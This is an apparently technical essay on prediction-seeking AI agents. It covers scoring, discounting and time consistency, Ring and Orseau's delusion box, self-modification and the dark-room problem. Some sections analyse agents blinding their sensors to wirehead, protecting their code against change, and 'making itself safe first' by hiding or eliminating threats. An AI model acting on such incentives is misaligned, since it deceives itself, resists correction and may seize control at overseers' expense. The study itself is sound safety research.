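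Aslanides describes Schmidhuber's proposal as closely related to the entropy-seeking agent, whose expected utility is also in bits. But an entropy-seeking agent would watch the coin forever, while an agent rewarded for progress would lose interest. Schmidhuber made this point with white noise, which has as much entropy as possible but contains no pattern for a predictor to learn.

However, progress and information need not be equal. For the agent with the fair and bent coins, the expected improvement when it scores the same toss again is 0.24 bits, compared with 0.15 bits of information, because the predictor has just adjusted to that toss. Progress also depends on the learner. A program too weak to find the pattern in an encrypted message makes no progress on it, so it would get no more reward from the message than from static. A prediction-seeking agent doesn't need progress, because it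 is rewarded as much for its thousandth correct forecast of a blank screen as for its first.

### A fixed target instead of a forecast

Another family of agents has preferences about observations, expressed as a target distribution g. The designer chooses g to give high probability to the observations the agent should bring about. The agent maximises the expected value of log g(o), whereas a prediction-seeking agent with the logarithmic score would maximise the expected value of log ρ(o | ha). The formulas look almost identical, but g stays fixed while ρ changes as the agent learns.

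Suppose g assigns a probability of 0.7 to green and 0.3 to red, and the agent's lamp is stuck on red. A prediction-seeking agent soon learns this and then loses almost nothing. The agent with the fixed target g loses 1.74 bits at every step, no matter how well it predicts the colour.

An agent that maximises expected log g is an ordinary utility-maximiser. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that any bounded utility function on observations equals log g plus a constant, for some target distribution g. For example, the agent in the first section that valued green at 1 and red at 0 behaves as if its target were 2/3 green and 1/3 red, since the base-two logarithms of these probabilities differ by 1.

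It may seem that such an agent would try to make its observations follow the distribution g, but it doesn't. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish maximising expected log g from matching g, which means minimising the divergence of the outcome probabilities p from g. The two are related by the same identity as a forecaster's expected loss:

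```
expected log g  =  −H(p) − D(p, g)
```

The agent is like a forecaster who must always announce g and can change only the world. Suppose it has a dial that sets the probability of green to any value p, and its target is again 0.7 green and 0.3 red.

| Probability of green | Entropy H(p) | Divergence D(p, g) | Expected log g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.88 |
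| 0 | 0 | 1.74 | −1.74 |

The maximiser sets the dial to 1 and always gets green. Its expected score is linear in p, so mixing in some red can only lower it. The matcher sets the dial to 0.7, where the divergence is zero. A prediction-seeking agent is indifferent between 0 and 1, because it can predict the colour with certainty at either setting.

The matcher needs an action whose outcome is itself random. If it has only two buttons, one for green and one for red, and calculates the divergence after choosing a button, it always presses green, because green gives a divergence of 0.51 and red gives 1.74. To match the target with these buttons, it has to choose between them at random and calculate the divergence before it knows its choice.

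If one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the second about 10% of the time, although always choosing the first would earn more. Millidge and colleagues use matching to explain this, since an agent that minimises divergence would do the same if its target were 90% and 10%. But minimising divergence doesn't explain why people would take the payoff rates as their target.

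They also argue that matching produces curiosity, because minimising the divergence amounts to maximising expected log g plus the entropy of future observations. That entropy includes both information and noise, which the matcher values equally. If g is uniform, meaning no observation is preferred, the matcher simply seeks entropy, so it would watch the untuned television.

### The objective of active inference

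Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, combines a fixed target with a reward for information. Its agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which Levine writes as

```
sum over steps of  ( expected value of −log g(x)  −  I(z; x) )
```

where x is the observation, z is the hidden state of the world, and I(z; x) is the mutual information between them, meaning how much the agent expects the observation to tell it about the state. Levine's example is a creature whose target puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37 °C. Cold is improbable under that target, so the creature puts on a coat.

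The split of entropy shows how this objective relates to the other two. For a single step, with noise now meaning the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state:

```
maximising expected log g minimises   divergence from g + noise + information
active inference minimises            divergence from g + noise
matching minimises                    divergence from g
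```

With a uniform target, the active inference agent cares only about information. With a sharply peaked target, it mostly pursues the preferred observation.

Critics of the theory object that an agent that minimised surprise would retreat to a dark room. Levine describes the target and the information term as the standard answers. This leaves open why the information term belongs in the objective. Millidge and colleagues complain that researchers in neuroscience and machine learning often justify such terms by intuition and add them to other objectives ad hoc. Levine defends the term as a substitute for planning that requires less computation. A perfect utility-maximiser seeks information when it will help later, but working that out may take more computation than a real agent can do, so the active inference agent values information directly.

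It is an imperfect substitute because the formula measures each step's information against what the agent would believe without the observations from earlier steps. The unknown bit that appears twice therefore counts as 1 bit at each step, or 2 in total, although the agent learns nothing from the second appearance. An information-seeking agent that measures how much its uncertainty falls over both steps counts 1 bit.

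The result also depends on what the designer includes in the hidden state. Suppose an active inference agent uses the dial to control the lamp, and its target is 0.7 green and 0.3 red. If the state contains only the dial setting, the colour is noise, and the agent sets the dial to 1. If the state also contains the lamp's colour, seeing the lamp reveals part of the state, so the randomness counts as information and the agent sets the dial to 0.7.

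## How horizon and discounting change the agent's choices

A prediction-seeking agent sometimes has to accept errors now in order to predict better later. Whether it does so depends on its horizon function w(t, k), the weight it gives at time t to utility at time k. The main choices are:

```
moving window    w(t, k) = 1 if k is among the next m steps, otherwise 0
single date      w(t, k) = 1 if k = t + m, otherwise 0
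geometric        w(t, k) = g^(k − t), for some g between 0 and 1
undiscounted     w(t, k) = 1 for every k
```

Ring and Orseau give the prediction-seeking agent the moving window and the knowledge-seeking agent the single date. Both shift as time passes. If m is 10, the window at step 100 ends at step 109, and one step later it ends at step 110. The knowledge-seeking agent's date stays m steps away and never arrives. (Strictly, Ring and Orseau's window covers m + 1 steps, because it includes both the current step and the one m steps later. Here m is the total number of steps.)

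With geometric discounting, each step counts g times as much as the one before. The weights add up to 1/(1 − g), which is 10 for g = 0.9, the same total as a window of ten steps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, justify this weighting for an agent that may die at each step with probability 1 − g and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The weights never reach zero, so Aslanides measures how far ahead the agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a given share of the total weight remains. Less than half remains after 7 steps if g is 0.9, and after 69 steps if g is 0.99.

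### Settling for noise, learning, or covering the sensor

Suppose a prediction-seeking agent has a camera and must commit to one of three options.

- Option A is to watch a lamp that shows green with probability 0.75 at every step. The agent predicts green and is right 75% of the time for ever.
- Option B is to watch a lamp that repeats a cycle of k colours. Each colour in the cycle is equally likely to be red or green, so the agent is right 50% of the time for k steps. It then knows the cycle and is always right.
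- Option C is to cover the camera. Fitting the cover takes j steps, during which the picture is a blur with so many possible forms that the agent is practically always wrong. It then sees only black and is always right.

If the window is at least as long as k and j, the expected numbers of correct predictions are:

```
A:  0.75m
B:  0.5k + (m − k)  =  m − k/2
C:  m − j
```

B beats A when m is more than 2k, and C beats A when m is more than 4j. C beats B when j is less than k/2, however long the window is. With geometric discounting, the values, multiplied by 1 − g to make them easier to compare, are:

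```
A:  0.75
B:  0.5(1 − g^k) + g^k  =  0.5 + 0.5g^k
C:  g^j
```

Now B beats A when g^k is more than 0.5, and C beats A when g^j is more than 0.75. The table gives the totals for a cycle of three colours before that multiplication.

| Option | Window m = 5 | Window m = 10 | Factor g = 0.8 | Factor g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: noisy lamp | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| B: repeating lamp, k = 3 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 3.78 | 8.65 |
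| C: cover, j = 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| C: cover, j = 2 | 3 | 8 | 3.2 | 8.1 |

If the agent misses one prediction while fitting the cover, it covers the camera in every column. If it misses two, the agent with a window of five steps chooses the noisy lamp, and the agent with a window of ten learns the cycle. But the longer window also makes the cover better than the noisy lamp. If the cycle had five colours, the agent with the longer window would score only 7.5 with B and 8 with the cover, so it would cover the camera. A horizon long enough to reward learning can therefore also reward covering the camera, and between the two, the agent chooses whichever makes it miss fewer predictions.

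Under geometric discounting, more patience can also make an agent switch from learning to blocking. Suppose k is 7 and j is 3. Covering the camera causes fewer errors in total than learning the cycle (3 against 3.5), but they all come at the start, when they count most. An agent with g = 0.9 chooses the noisy lamp, one with g = 0.91 learns the cycle, and one with g = 0.99 covers the camera. An agent with a moving window would never choose to learn this cycle.

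With the single date, an agent counting correct predictions would ignore these losses. It would be indifferent between B and C, because it would be certain to predict correctly on that date under both, as long as learning or fitting the cover ends before then.

The agent's choice also depends on how its predictions are scored. Under the logarithmic score, it loses 0.81 bits at every step with the noisy lamp and 1 bit at each of the first k steps with the repeating lamp. With k = 3, learning the cycle is better than the noisy lamp if the window is at least four steps long, whereas an agent that counts hits needs a window of more than six. If the blur has a thousand equally likely forms, an agent with the logarithmic score loses about 10 bits at each step of fitting the cover, so it would rather learn the cycle than spend even one step on the cover.

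Aslanides's simulations show a similar effect of the horizon in reward-seeking agents. In one environment, an agent could take small rewards immediately or work for six steps towards a large one. An agent that knew the environment pursued the large reward only if it planned at least six steps ahead. In another environment, a grid world, reaching a certain tile would alter the agent's sensors so that every later reward was the maximum. The agent searched for ordinary rewards until the tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then headed straight for it.

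### Plans that the agent later abandons

A moving window can make an agent abandon its plan even when it has learned nothing new. Suppose an agent with a window of ten steps is watching the noisy lamp. In five steps it will have its only chance to cover the camera, and covering it would cause two misses.

| Time of the calculation | Steps in the window from the chance onwards | Value of covering | Value of not covering |
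|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps before | 5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| On arrival | 10 | 8 | 7.5 |

The agent plans to leave the camera uncovered, and then covers it. Its choice changes because the window now includes five more steps of easily predicted darkness, though the lamp and the cover are the same as before. The agent doesn't foresee this change because it calculates value with the time of decision t fixed, as if its later choices will follow today's weights. If it did foresee the change, it would give up as much as 0.75 of a correct prediction to have the cover locked away.

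People show a similar reversal with money. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

An agent is time-consistent if it never has a reason to change its plans merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds in every environment exactly when, for each time t, there is a number α(t) such that

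```
w(t, k)  =  α(t) × w(1, k)     for every k ≥ t
```

For the agent to keep ranking plans the same way over time, the ratio between the weights of any two future dates has to stay the same. The weights can all grow or shrink by the same factor, since that doesn't affect the ranking. But if the ratio changed, the agent would change how it ranks some pair of rewards, one on each date. With the moving window, the ratio does change. When m = 10, an agent at step 1 gives step 10 a weight of 1 and step 11 a weight of 0, but at step 2 it gives both a weight of 1.

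Geometric discounting makes an agent's choices consistent over time, because waiting one step divides all the remaining weights by the discount factor g and so leaves their ratios unchanged. Lattimore and Hutter credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing that no other discounting is consistent if weights depend only on how far away a reward is. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is consistent because it uses geometric discounting with g = 1/2, but their other three agents are not.

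A window with a fixed end date is also consistent. If the agent with the camera cared only about the ten steps up to a fixed date, it would compare 3 with 3.75 both in advance and on arrival, and leave the camera uncovered. However, the designer has to know the agent's lifetime beforehand. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) builds consistency into its definition by fixing one weight for each date and requiring the weights to have a finite sum.

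An agent whose preferences are inconsistent over time can end up with no reward at all. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can stop at any step to collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, and a little more at each later one. An agent with a window of two steps always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything, while an agent with geometric discounting eventually stops.

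The knowledge-seeking agent's moving date can cause the same endless delay. Suppose there is only one experiment, and it takes one step. The agent will know the result by its date whether it does the experiment now or at the next step, so the two choices are tied. Ring and Orseau break ties by a fixed order of actions, and if waiting comes first, the agent waits forever.

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose its best action given what they will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a policy exists from which none of these players would want to deviate alone, but there may be several such policies. The waiting example has two, one that stops at any odd step and one that stops at any even step. Lattimore and Hutter take this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights.

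Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, judged by its original weights, is limited by how much the weights change from step to step, so small inconsistencies do little harm. A designer can therefore cut off geometric discounting at a great depth with little effect, but a shallow cut has a larger effect. Aslanides gave some agents a discount factor of 0.99 but let them plan only six steps ahead. About 94% of the weight lay beyond the cut, so in practice these agents had something close to a moving window.

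### Counting errors without discounting

Without discounting, all three camera options bring an infinite expected number of correct predictions, so the total can't rank them. Lattimore and Hutter's proof that an optimal policy exists requires the expected value of future rewards to shrink towards zero. The designer of a reward-seeking agent could make the environment's rewards shrink over time, but a prediction-seeking agent's utility function assigns 1 to every correct prediction, however late. If the agent instead maximizes its average score over time, the noisy lamp scores 0.75 and the other two options score 1, so the agent is indifferent between learning and covering the camera, however many correct predictions each one loses at the start.

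Minimising errors is the same as maximising correct predictions in a finite window, but it works better over an endless future. The noisy lamp then causes infinitely many errors, while the repeating lamp causes k/2 on average and the cover causes j. An agent that minimises the total would accept a million errors to escape the noisy lamp.

The repeating lamp is not a special case. By the earlier halving argument, a Solomonoff predictor makes at most about K errors on any deterministic sequence whose shortest program is K bits long. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also limits the total probability that the predictor gives to wrong observations. If p(t) is the probability it gave to the actual observation at step t, and w is the starting weight of the true program, then

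```
sum of (1 − p(t))  ≤  sum of −ln p(t)  =  −ln( p(1) × p(2) × ... )  ≤  ln(1/w)
```

The first inequality holds because 1 − p is never greater than −ln p. The second holds because the product is the probability that the mixture gave to the whole sequence, which is at least w. With w = 2^−K, the limit is about 0.69K. If a predictor always names the most probable observation, each error adds at least 1/2 to the sum on the left, so the predictor makes at most about 1.4K errors. Leike reports that figure, and the halving argument lowers it to K. The middle expression is the total logarithmic loss, which is at most K bits even over an endless future.

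The same argument applies to an agent that acts in a deterministic environment, because the true program predicts every observation correctly whatever the agent does. But the limit applies only to what the agent observes, not to the results of actions it doesn't take.

A finite total of errors also does not determine when the errors will occur. A short program can generate a sequence in which a lamp shows green a million times and then red forever, yet a predictor that expects green will be wrong at step 1,000,001. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is therefore too optimistic about some sequences when it describes the predictor as highly reliable after a relatively short initial segment of any deterministic computable sequence. Leike notes that the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function, so no program can calculate a schedule for its decline.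 An agent with a window of ten steps may therefore get little benefit from a limit on total errors over the whole future.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* focuses on future errors, since past errors usually no longer matter. The halving argument also limits future errors. If the true program now holds one eighth of the remaining weight, the predictor will make at most three more errors.

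No computer program can match this guarantee for all computable sequences. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) points out that every computable predictor makes infinitely many errors on some sequences. The contrary lamp, which always shows the colour the predictor didn't name, produces such a sequence.

Noise makes the error total infinite even for an ideal predictor. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives the example of a dealer with two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with four white and two black. The dealer chooses between them by a fixed rule. A player who knows the rule still guesses the colour wrongly on a third of the throws, so the errors accumulate without limit. They also do so with the noisy lamp, where the agent is wrong only a quarter of the time, so the two infinite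 totals can't be used to rank the lamp against the dice game. Over any finite window, the lamp has the lower expected total.

The number of extra errors a Solomonoff predictor makes, compared with the informed player, also has no fixed limit, but it grows at most in proportion to the square root of the informed player's errors. If the dealer's rule takes 20 bits to describe, Hutter's formula allows up to about 440 extra errors in 10,000 throws, on top of about 3,333 unavoidable ones. This estimate leaves out a constant that depends on the choice of programming language.

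Learning through noise can also require a much longer horizon. Hutter supposes that each throw costs $3 to play and returns $5 for a correct guess, so a player who is wrong less than 40% of the time profits in the long run. For the 20-bit rule, his formula guarantees an expected profit only after about 4,600 throws, again leaving out a constant, though fewer may be enough. In a deterministic world of the same complexity, the predictor would make at most about 20 errors.

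### Looking only one step ahead

An agent with a window of one step considers only its next observation, so it never gives up accuracy at that step for a later gain. If it doesn't know the repeating lamp's cycle and the cover takes at least one step to fit, its chance of being right is 0.75 with the noisy lamp, 0.5 with the repeating lamp, and almost zero while fitting the cover. It therefore chooses the noisy lamp.

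The one-step agent still learns from whatever it sees, because it updates its weights after every observation. Suppose the noisy lamp broke down, leaving the agent only the repeating lamp to watch until the repair. After three steps the agent would know the three-colour cycle and could predict that lamp's colour correctly at every step, so it would ignore the noisy lamp when it came back on.

A one-step agent also still prefers some actions to others, because some make the next observation easier to predict. If a shutter blacked out the camera immediately, with no blur, the agent would close it. A one-step agent would have no preference only under Hibbard's 2012 indexing, which leaves the immediate result out of the comparison between actions.

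An agent that considers only the next observation can still make a large change through a series of small ones, without any planning. If a blind closes in ten stages, and each stage makes the next picture slightly more predictable, the agent will close it completely. It would stop if a single stage blurred the picture, even for one step. Aslanides saw a similar effect in his mazes, where planning two steps ahead was often enough because the agent could move towards whichever neighbouring tile looked promising. A short horizon therefore prevents the agent from sacrificing accuracy now for accuracy later, but the agent can still influence the next observation, including through its forecast if the forecast can affect the outcome.

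## Acting to make observations easy to predict

An agent can make its observations predictable by covering its camera, without changing anything it was looking at. Ring and Orseau study this kind of shortcut with a delusion box, a device that lets an agent overwrite its own observations before it receives them. They compare this shortcut to a known problem in robot design. A designer who wants a robot to explore rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and the robot learns to drive in circles.

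The box sits between the agent and an inner environment. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program, d, to the box. The inner environment returns an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). The box starts with a program that leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always outputs green. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it can't react to the deception.

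### Would a prediction-seeking agent use the box?

Ring and Orseau argue that it would, as follows:

1. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so a predictor makes few errors in an environment that started with a high weight.
2. The environments that contain a box have more weight together than the true environment, which is only one of them.
3. The agent therefore needs fewer errors to learn that it has some box than to learn which environment it is in.
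4. Once the environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent can program the box to output a sequence it can predict.
5. Observations from the inner environment might still cause errors, so the agent blocks them.

Hibbard remarks that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally. Ring and Orseau themselves call them "arguments" for "statements" rather than proofs of theorems.

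The weakest step is the claim that the agent will discover the box through its errors. Suppose that for every possible inner environment, the prior includes one version with a box and one without. As long as the agent leaves the box alone, both versions predict the same observations, so every error that eliminates one also eliminates the other. If adding a box makes the program five bits longer, the version with the box has 1/32 of the weight of the version without it, and this ratio will be the same after a thousand errors. The ratio can change only if the agent sends a program to the box. Ring and Orseau deal with this in a footnote by assuming that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as the argument requires, but a prediction-seeking agent has less reason to explore than most agents do.

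However, the agent may not need to be confident that the box exists. Suppose that sending a program has no effect if there is no box, and that the agent would otherwise predict the next colour correctly 75% of the time. It can program the box to output the colour it was going to predict anyway. If the box has a 1 in 33 chance of existing, this raises the agent's chance of being right from 75% to 75.8%. The agent will therefore try the box immediately, even though it thinks the box probably doesn't exist.

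If a failed attempt makes prediction harder, the agent needs more confidence before trying. Suppose that without a box, the attempt jolts the camera and lowers the chance of a correct prediction to 0.5 for that step. An agent with a window of one step will try the box only if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. If the window is ten steps and one attempt shows whether the box works, a probability above 1/11 is enough, because success would improve predictions for the rest of the window. An agent might also start with a dogmatic belief that touching the box leads to years of chaos, and so may never find out otherwise.

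The argument also assumes that the agent can predict the box's output perfectly. This requires the agent to choose the program before predicting and to know what the box does with that program. Some candidate environments contain a box that works for a million steps and then fails, and earlier success does not rule them out. The agent's expected accuracy with the box is therefore slightly below 100%.

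The box can prevent only errors that the agent would otherwise still make. Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic, so an agent makes only finitely many errors even if it keeps watching the inner environment. Once it can predict that environment perfectly, using the box and leaving it alone are equally good, and the agent chooses between them by Ring and Orseau's fixed order of actions. The box has a lasting advantage only if the inner environment is noisy, or so complex that the agent will still be making errors at the end of its horizon.

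The conclusion is therefore plausible for a complex or noisy world, but it doesn't follow from the number of errors alone. The result would also be worse than for a reward-seeking agent, which needs to overwrite only its reward, because the prediction-seeking agent has to overwrite everything it might fail to predict. Ring and Orseau describe this as the agent blinding itself to the real world.

### Why a knowledge-seeking agent would leave the box alone

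The agent learns nothing about the inner environment from an output it has programmed itself. Suppose the environments with a box start with half of the total weight, divided equally among 16 inner environments that the agent could tell apart by looking. If the agent always blocks its observations, all 16 remain possible, so the remaining weight can't fall below 1/2. If it looks, the remaining weight can fall to 1/32. The knowledge-seeking agent acts to minimize this weight, so it looks.

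Ring and Orseau make this argument for the non-learning version of the agent and conclude only that it won't use the box "consistently". It might still send the box a few programs to find out how it works, since only its knowledge at a later date counts.

In the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that an agent can't fake knowledge because it already knows whatever it would put into its environment. He suspects that seeking knowledge may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. His explanation assumes that the agent can foresee what its own program will output. An agent with limited computing power might not be able to, and could then surprise itself with the results of a long calculation. Orseau also concedes that his original agent's addiction to noise could fairly be called self-delusion.

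### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, nothing can harm the agent while it is blind. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and change the code. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs the code. Each action now includes the code the agent wants to run next, and each observation includes the code it will actually run. The agent can then "die", meaning that its code may change into something that no longer pursues its utility.

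In one hypothetical case, only two programs are possible: the prediction-seeking agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to let every observation through unchanged. If the agent becomes the simpleton, it receives raw observations from a complex world and makes many prediction errors for a long time, so it tries to avoid this change. In this respect it behaves like a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is still the original.

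This result depends on the choice of simpleton. In Ring and Orseau's parallel case for the reward-seeking agent, the simpleton makes the box output 0 forever. A prediction-seeking agent would lose nothing by turning into that simpleton, because a constant 0 is easy to predict. The agent protects its code only if it needs that code to keep its observations predictable.

When survival does matter, the agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". To live longer, it needs information about the world, but gathering it causes prediction errors and may be dangerous. They suspect the agent would find the delusion box quite appealing.

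The dilemma may be less severe than they suggest, because the box can run any function of the inner observation. The agent could program a filter that shows black in normal conditions and red when danger approaches, rather than choose between seeing everything and seeing nothing.

Suppose danger comes with probability 0.01 at each step. An agent with the filter sees the warning and escapes, while a blind agent turns into the simpleton and from then on predicts correctly only half the time. The agent with the filter always predicts black, so each warning costs it one error. The expected numbers of correct predictions are:

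| Window | Blind | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 10 steps | 9.73 | 9.90 |
| 100 steps | 81.4 | 99.0 |

The filter is better for any window of four steps or more. If the agent could recognise danger only by studying complicated, noisy observations, it would make more prediction errors in getting the warning, and it might prefer to be blind.

The agent also has to learn what is dangerous, and avoiding apparent dangers can prevent it from doing so. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes a survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers such an environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will never discover whether the action has become harmless.

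Ring and Orseau suggest another solution for the goal-seeking agent, which faces a similar conflict. It could first make itself safe, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment, and then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent has the same reason to make itself safe first, so it may change its environment a great deal even if its ultimate aim is to see nothing.

### Accepting the Simpleton Gambit

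Orseau and Ring introduced the Simpleton Gambit in their companion paper to examine whether various agents, including a predictive one, would modify themselves to their own detriment. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that can get an extremely high reward, but only by making itself unable to take any action afterwards except a default one. A utility-maximiser accepts because no other action brings as much utility.

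A prediction-seeking agent could be offered a predictable world, rather than a high reward, in exchange for giving up its intelligence. Suppose it predicts a lamp's colour correctly 75% of the time and is told that the lamp will stay green forever if it becomes a simpleton. By the definition of its utility, it should accept if it believes the offer. It would no longer need its old predictor, since a program that always predicts "green" would be right every time.

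The agent's main concern would be whether the offer is genuine. According to LessWrong, an agent that accepts by mistake gets a very low payoff because it can no longer act. If the lamp would behave like a fair coin toss after a false offer, the agent should accept when it thinks the offer is more than 50% likely to be genuine. The same utility function makes the agent resist Ring and Orseau's simpleton, which would expose it to a complex world.

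An agent could also rewrite its utility function so that every prediction counts as correct. Hibbard proves that an agent won't do this if it discounts geometrically, the environment can't access its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges the change by its present utility function, under which its future mistakes would still count as mistakes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes more generally that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of each modification and evaluates the future by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means that the agent keeps its goal. An agent whose goal is to predict correctly can still make the world easier to predict.

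### Scoring the world instead of the observation

To prevent self-delusion, Hibbard proposes calculating utility from a model of the environment rather than from observations. He takes the idea from human motives and gives his dogs as an example. He cannot see them as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. He judges this from his mental model, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

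The agent first spends a training period learning a model q, which is the single program that best explains its history once shorter programs have received higher starting weights. Its utility function contains a description of something in the world, which the agent matches to a variable in the model. It then averages over the hidden states z that the model considers possible:

```
u(h)  =  sum over z of  P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)
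```

In both of Hibbard's worked examples, the utility is a kind of predictive accuracy. In the simpler one, a true-or-false variable s keeps its value except at every fourth step, when the environment draws a new value at random. The agent scores 1 if it predicted s correctly and 0 otherwise. It knows when each draw will come, so it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, averaging 0.875. If it used the box all the time, it would lose track of s and average 0.5.

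An agent rewarded for predicting its observations would prefer the box, since the box would raise its average from 0.875 to 1. Hibbard's remedy therefore does work against the box, even when the utility is predictive accuracy. But in both of his examples, the agent's actions can't change the environment's variables. Suppose the agent also had a lever that froze s at its present value:

| What the agent must predict | Box off | Box always on | Lever pulled, box off |
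|---|---|---|---|
| Its observation | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| The variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent that predicts its observations is indifferent between the box and the lever, while Hibbard's agent pulls the lever. The remedy removes the incentive to tamper with the sensor but not the incentive to make the world more predictable. Similarly, if people bet on the real air temperature at an airport rather than on a thermometer's reading, they would gain nothing by warming the sensor, but anyone able to warm the air would still gain by doing so.

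After pulling the lever, Hibbard's agent no longer needs to look at s, so it loses nothing by turning on the box. Hibbard notes that, more generally, if the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned an accurate model of it, further observation has no extra value under a model-based utility.

In his other example, the environment has three variables, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v, and has to state the value of r, which it never observes directly. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The variable s becomes true if exactly one of the previous values of r and v was true, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.

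An agent that keeps watching always knows r, because r is the value s had one step earlier. If it uses the box for one step, it has to calculate the missing value of s from the other variables and is right 99% of the time, so even a brief delusion makes it slightly less accurate. If it never looks again, the random reversals accumulate and its accuracy falls towards 50%.

However, the agent's utility in this example is the probability that its model assigns to its answer, and the answer is never checked. The utility therefore measures the agent's confidence, which may differ from its accuracy. The agent can't choose a model just to raise its confidence, since it selects the model by how well it explains the past. But it keeps only the most probable model and ignores the chance that another is correct. If two models have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each assigns probability 1 to a different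 value of r, the agent gets a utility of 1 for an answer that has only a 60% chance of being right.

The designer also has to describe in advance the parts of the world the agent must predict. If the description matches nothing in the learned model, the agent fails or keeps searching. If it matches several variables, the agent may be scored on one that is easy to predict. Hibbard acknowledges that his approach won't work in arbitrary environments, and that he demonstrates it by example rather than proving that a broad class of agents avoids delusion.

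### The dark room

According to Friston's free-energy principle, the basis of active inference, organisms act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that an organism's own model gives to its sensations. The principle is therefore open to the objection that an organism minimising surprise would retreat to a dark room.

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply that surprise is always relative to a model. An animal whose model leads it to expect light, food and movement would find a dark room very surprising, so it would leave.

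This reply works only if the animal's expectations change little with experience. Suppose an animal expects light with probability 0.9 in every hour, regardless of experience. Its surprise is then 3.3 bits in each dark hour, or 332 bits over 100 hours. A learning agent could estimate the probability of darkness as the number of dark hours so far plus one, divided by the total number of hours plus two. Its surprise would be 1 bit in the first dark hour, 0.58 bits in the second, and only 6.7 bits over all 100. After a few days, leaving the room would surprise it more than staying.

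The reply therefore relies on a fixed target distribution, which a prediction-seeking agent doesn't have. Orseau describes the same danger in the MIRI interview. An agent that aimed to predict all possible futures might jump into a trap where its observations were the same whatever it did, because its predictions would then be optimal.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, object that fixed expectations make the theory too flexible, because a theorist can explain any behaviour by saying that the organism predicted it would behave that way. Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that curiosity gives an organism a reason to explore, because it wants to reduce its uncertainty. That may explain why animals leave dark rooms, but it doesn't apply to a prediction-seeking agent, which prefers watching a blank screen to discovering an unknown bit.

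Steadily growing hunger is easy to predict, so it wouldn't drive a prediction-seeking agent out of a dark room. A more practical answer is that the agent would starve there, but this would matter to it only if its horizon extended to its death and it counted the correct predictions it would miss by dying.

### Agents trained to avoid surprise

In experiments, agents that minimise surprise have learned to do more than hide. Berseth and colleagues trained their SMiRL agents by alternating between updating a model of past states and improving the policy. Without task rewards, the agents learned to play the video games Tetris and Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling, and escape enemies in a maze.

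These agents became active because doing nothing would have brought more surprise. In Tetris, pieces keep falling whatever the player does, so an idle player's stack grows and the board keeps reaching new configurations. Clearing rows returns the board to familiar ones. Under a model that counts how often each state has occurred, a board that never repeats over 16 steps has 4 bits of entropy per state, compared with 1 bit for a board that alternates between two configurations. Berseth and colleagues give a similar explanation for the humanoid, which finds a stable pose as outside forces disturb it.

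But a Tetris agent can act only by moving the pieces. It can't look away from the screen or stop new pieces from appearing, so its success doesn't show that it would choose to play if it could do either. The maze results also fit a more passive interpretation, because fleeing from enemies, though it takes skill, is a way of withdrawing from a source of surprise.

A surprise-minimising agent has little to do in a calm environment. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) address this in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They note that whether minimising or maximising surprise produces useful behaviour depends on how much entropy the environment naturally has. Their agent switches between the two objectives according to how much control over entropy each one gives it. This makes the agent more active in calm environments, but it no longer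 only minimises surprise.

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that see only part of their environment and use a learned model to estimate the rest. Their objective is to reduce the entropy of the estimated state of the world, rather than the entropy of the images they receive. Looking away from an object doesn't help, because the agent becomes uncertain about its state once it is out of view. This objective resembles Hibbard's remedy, applied in an environment that the agents can influence. The agents learned to gather information by finding moving objects and to make the world more predictable by controlling them, as his argument would lead one to expect.

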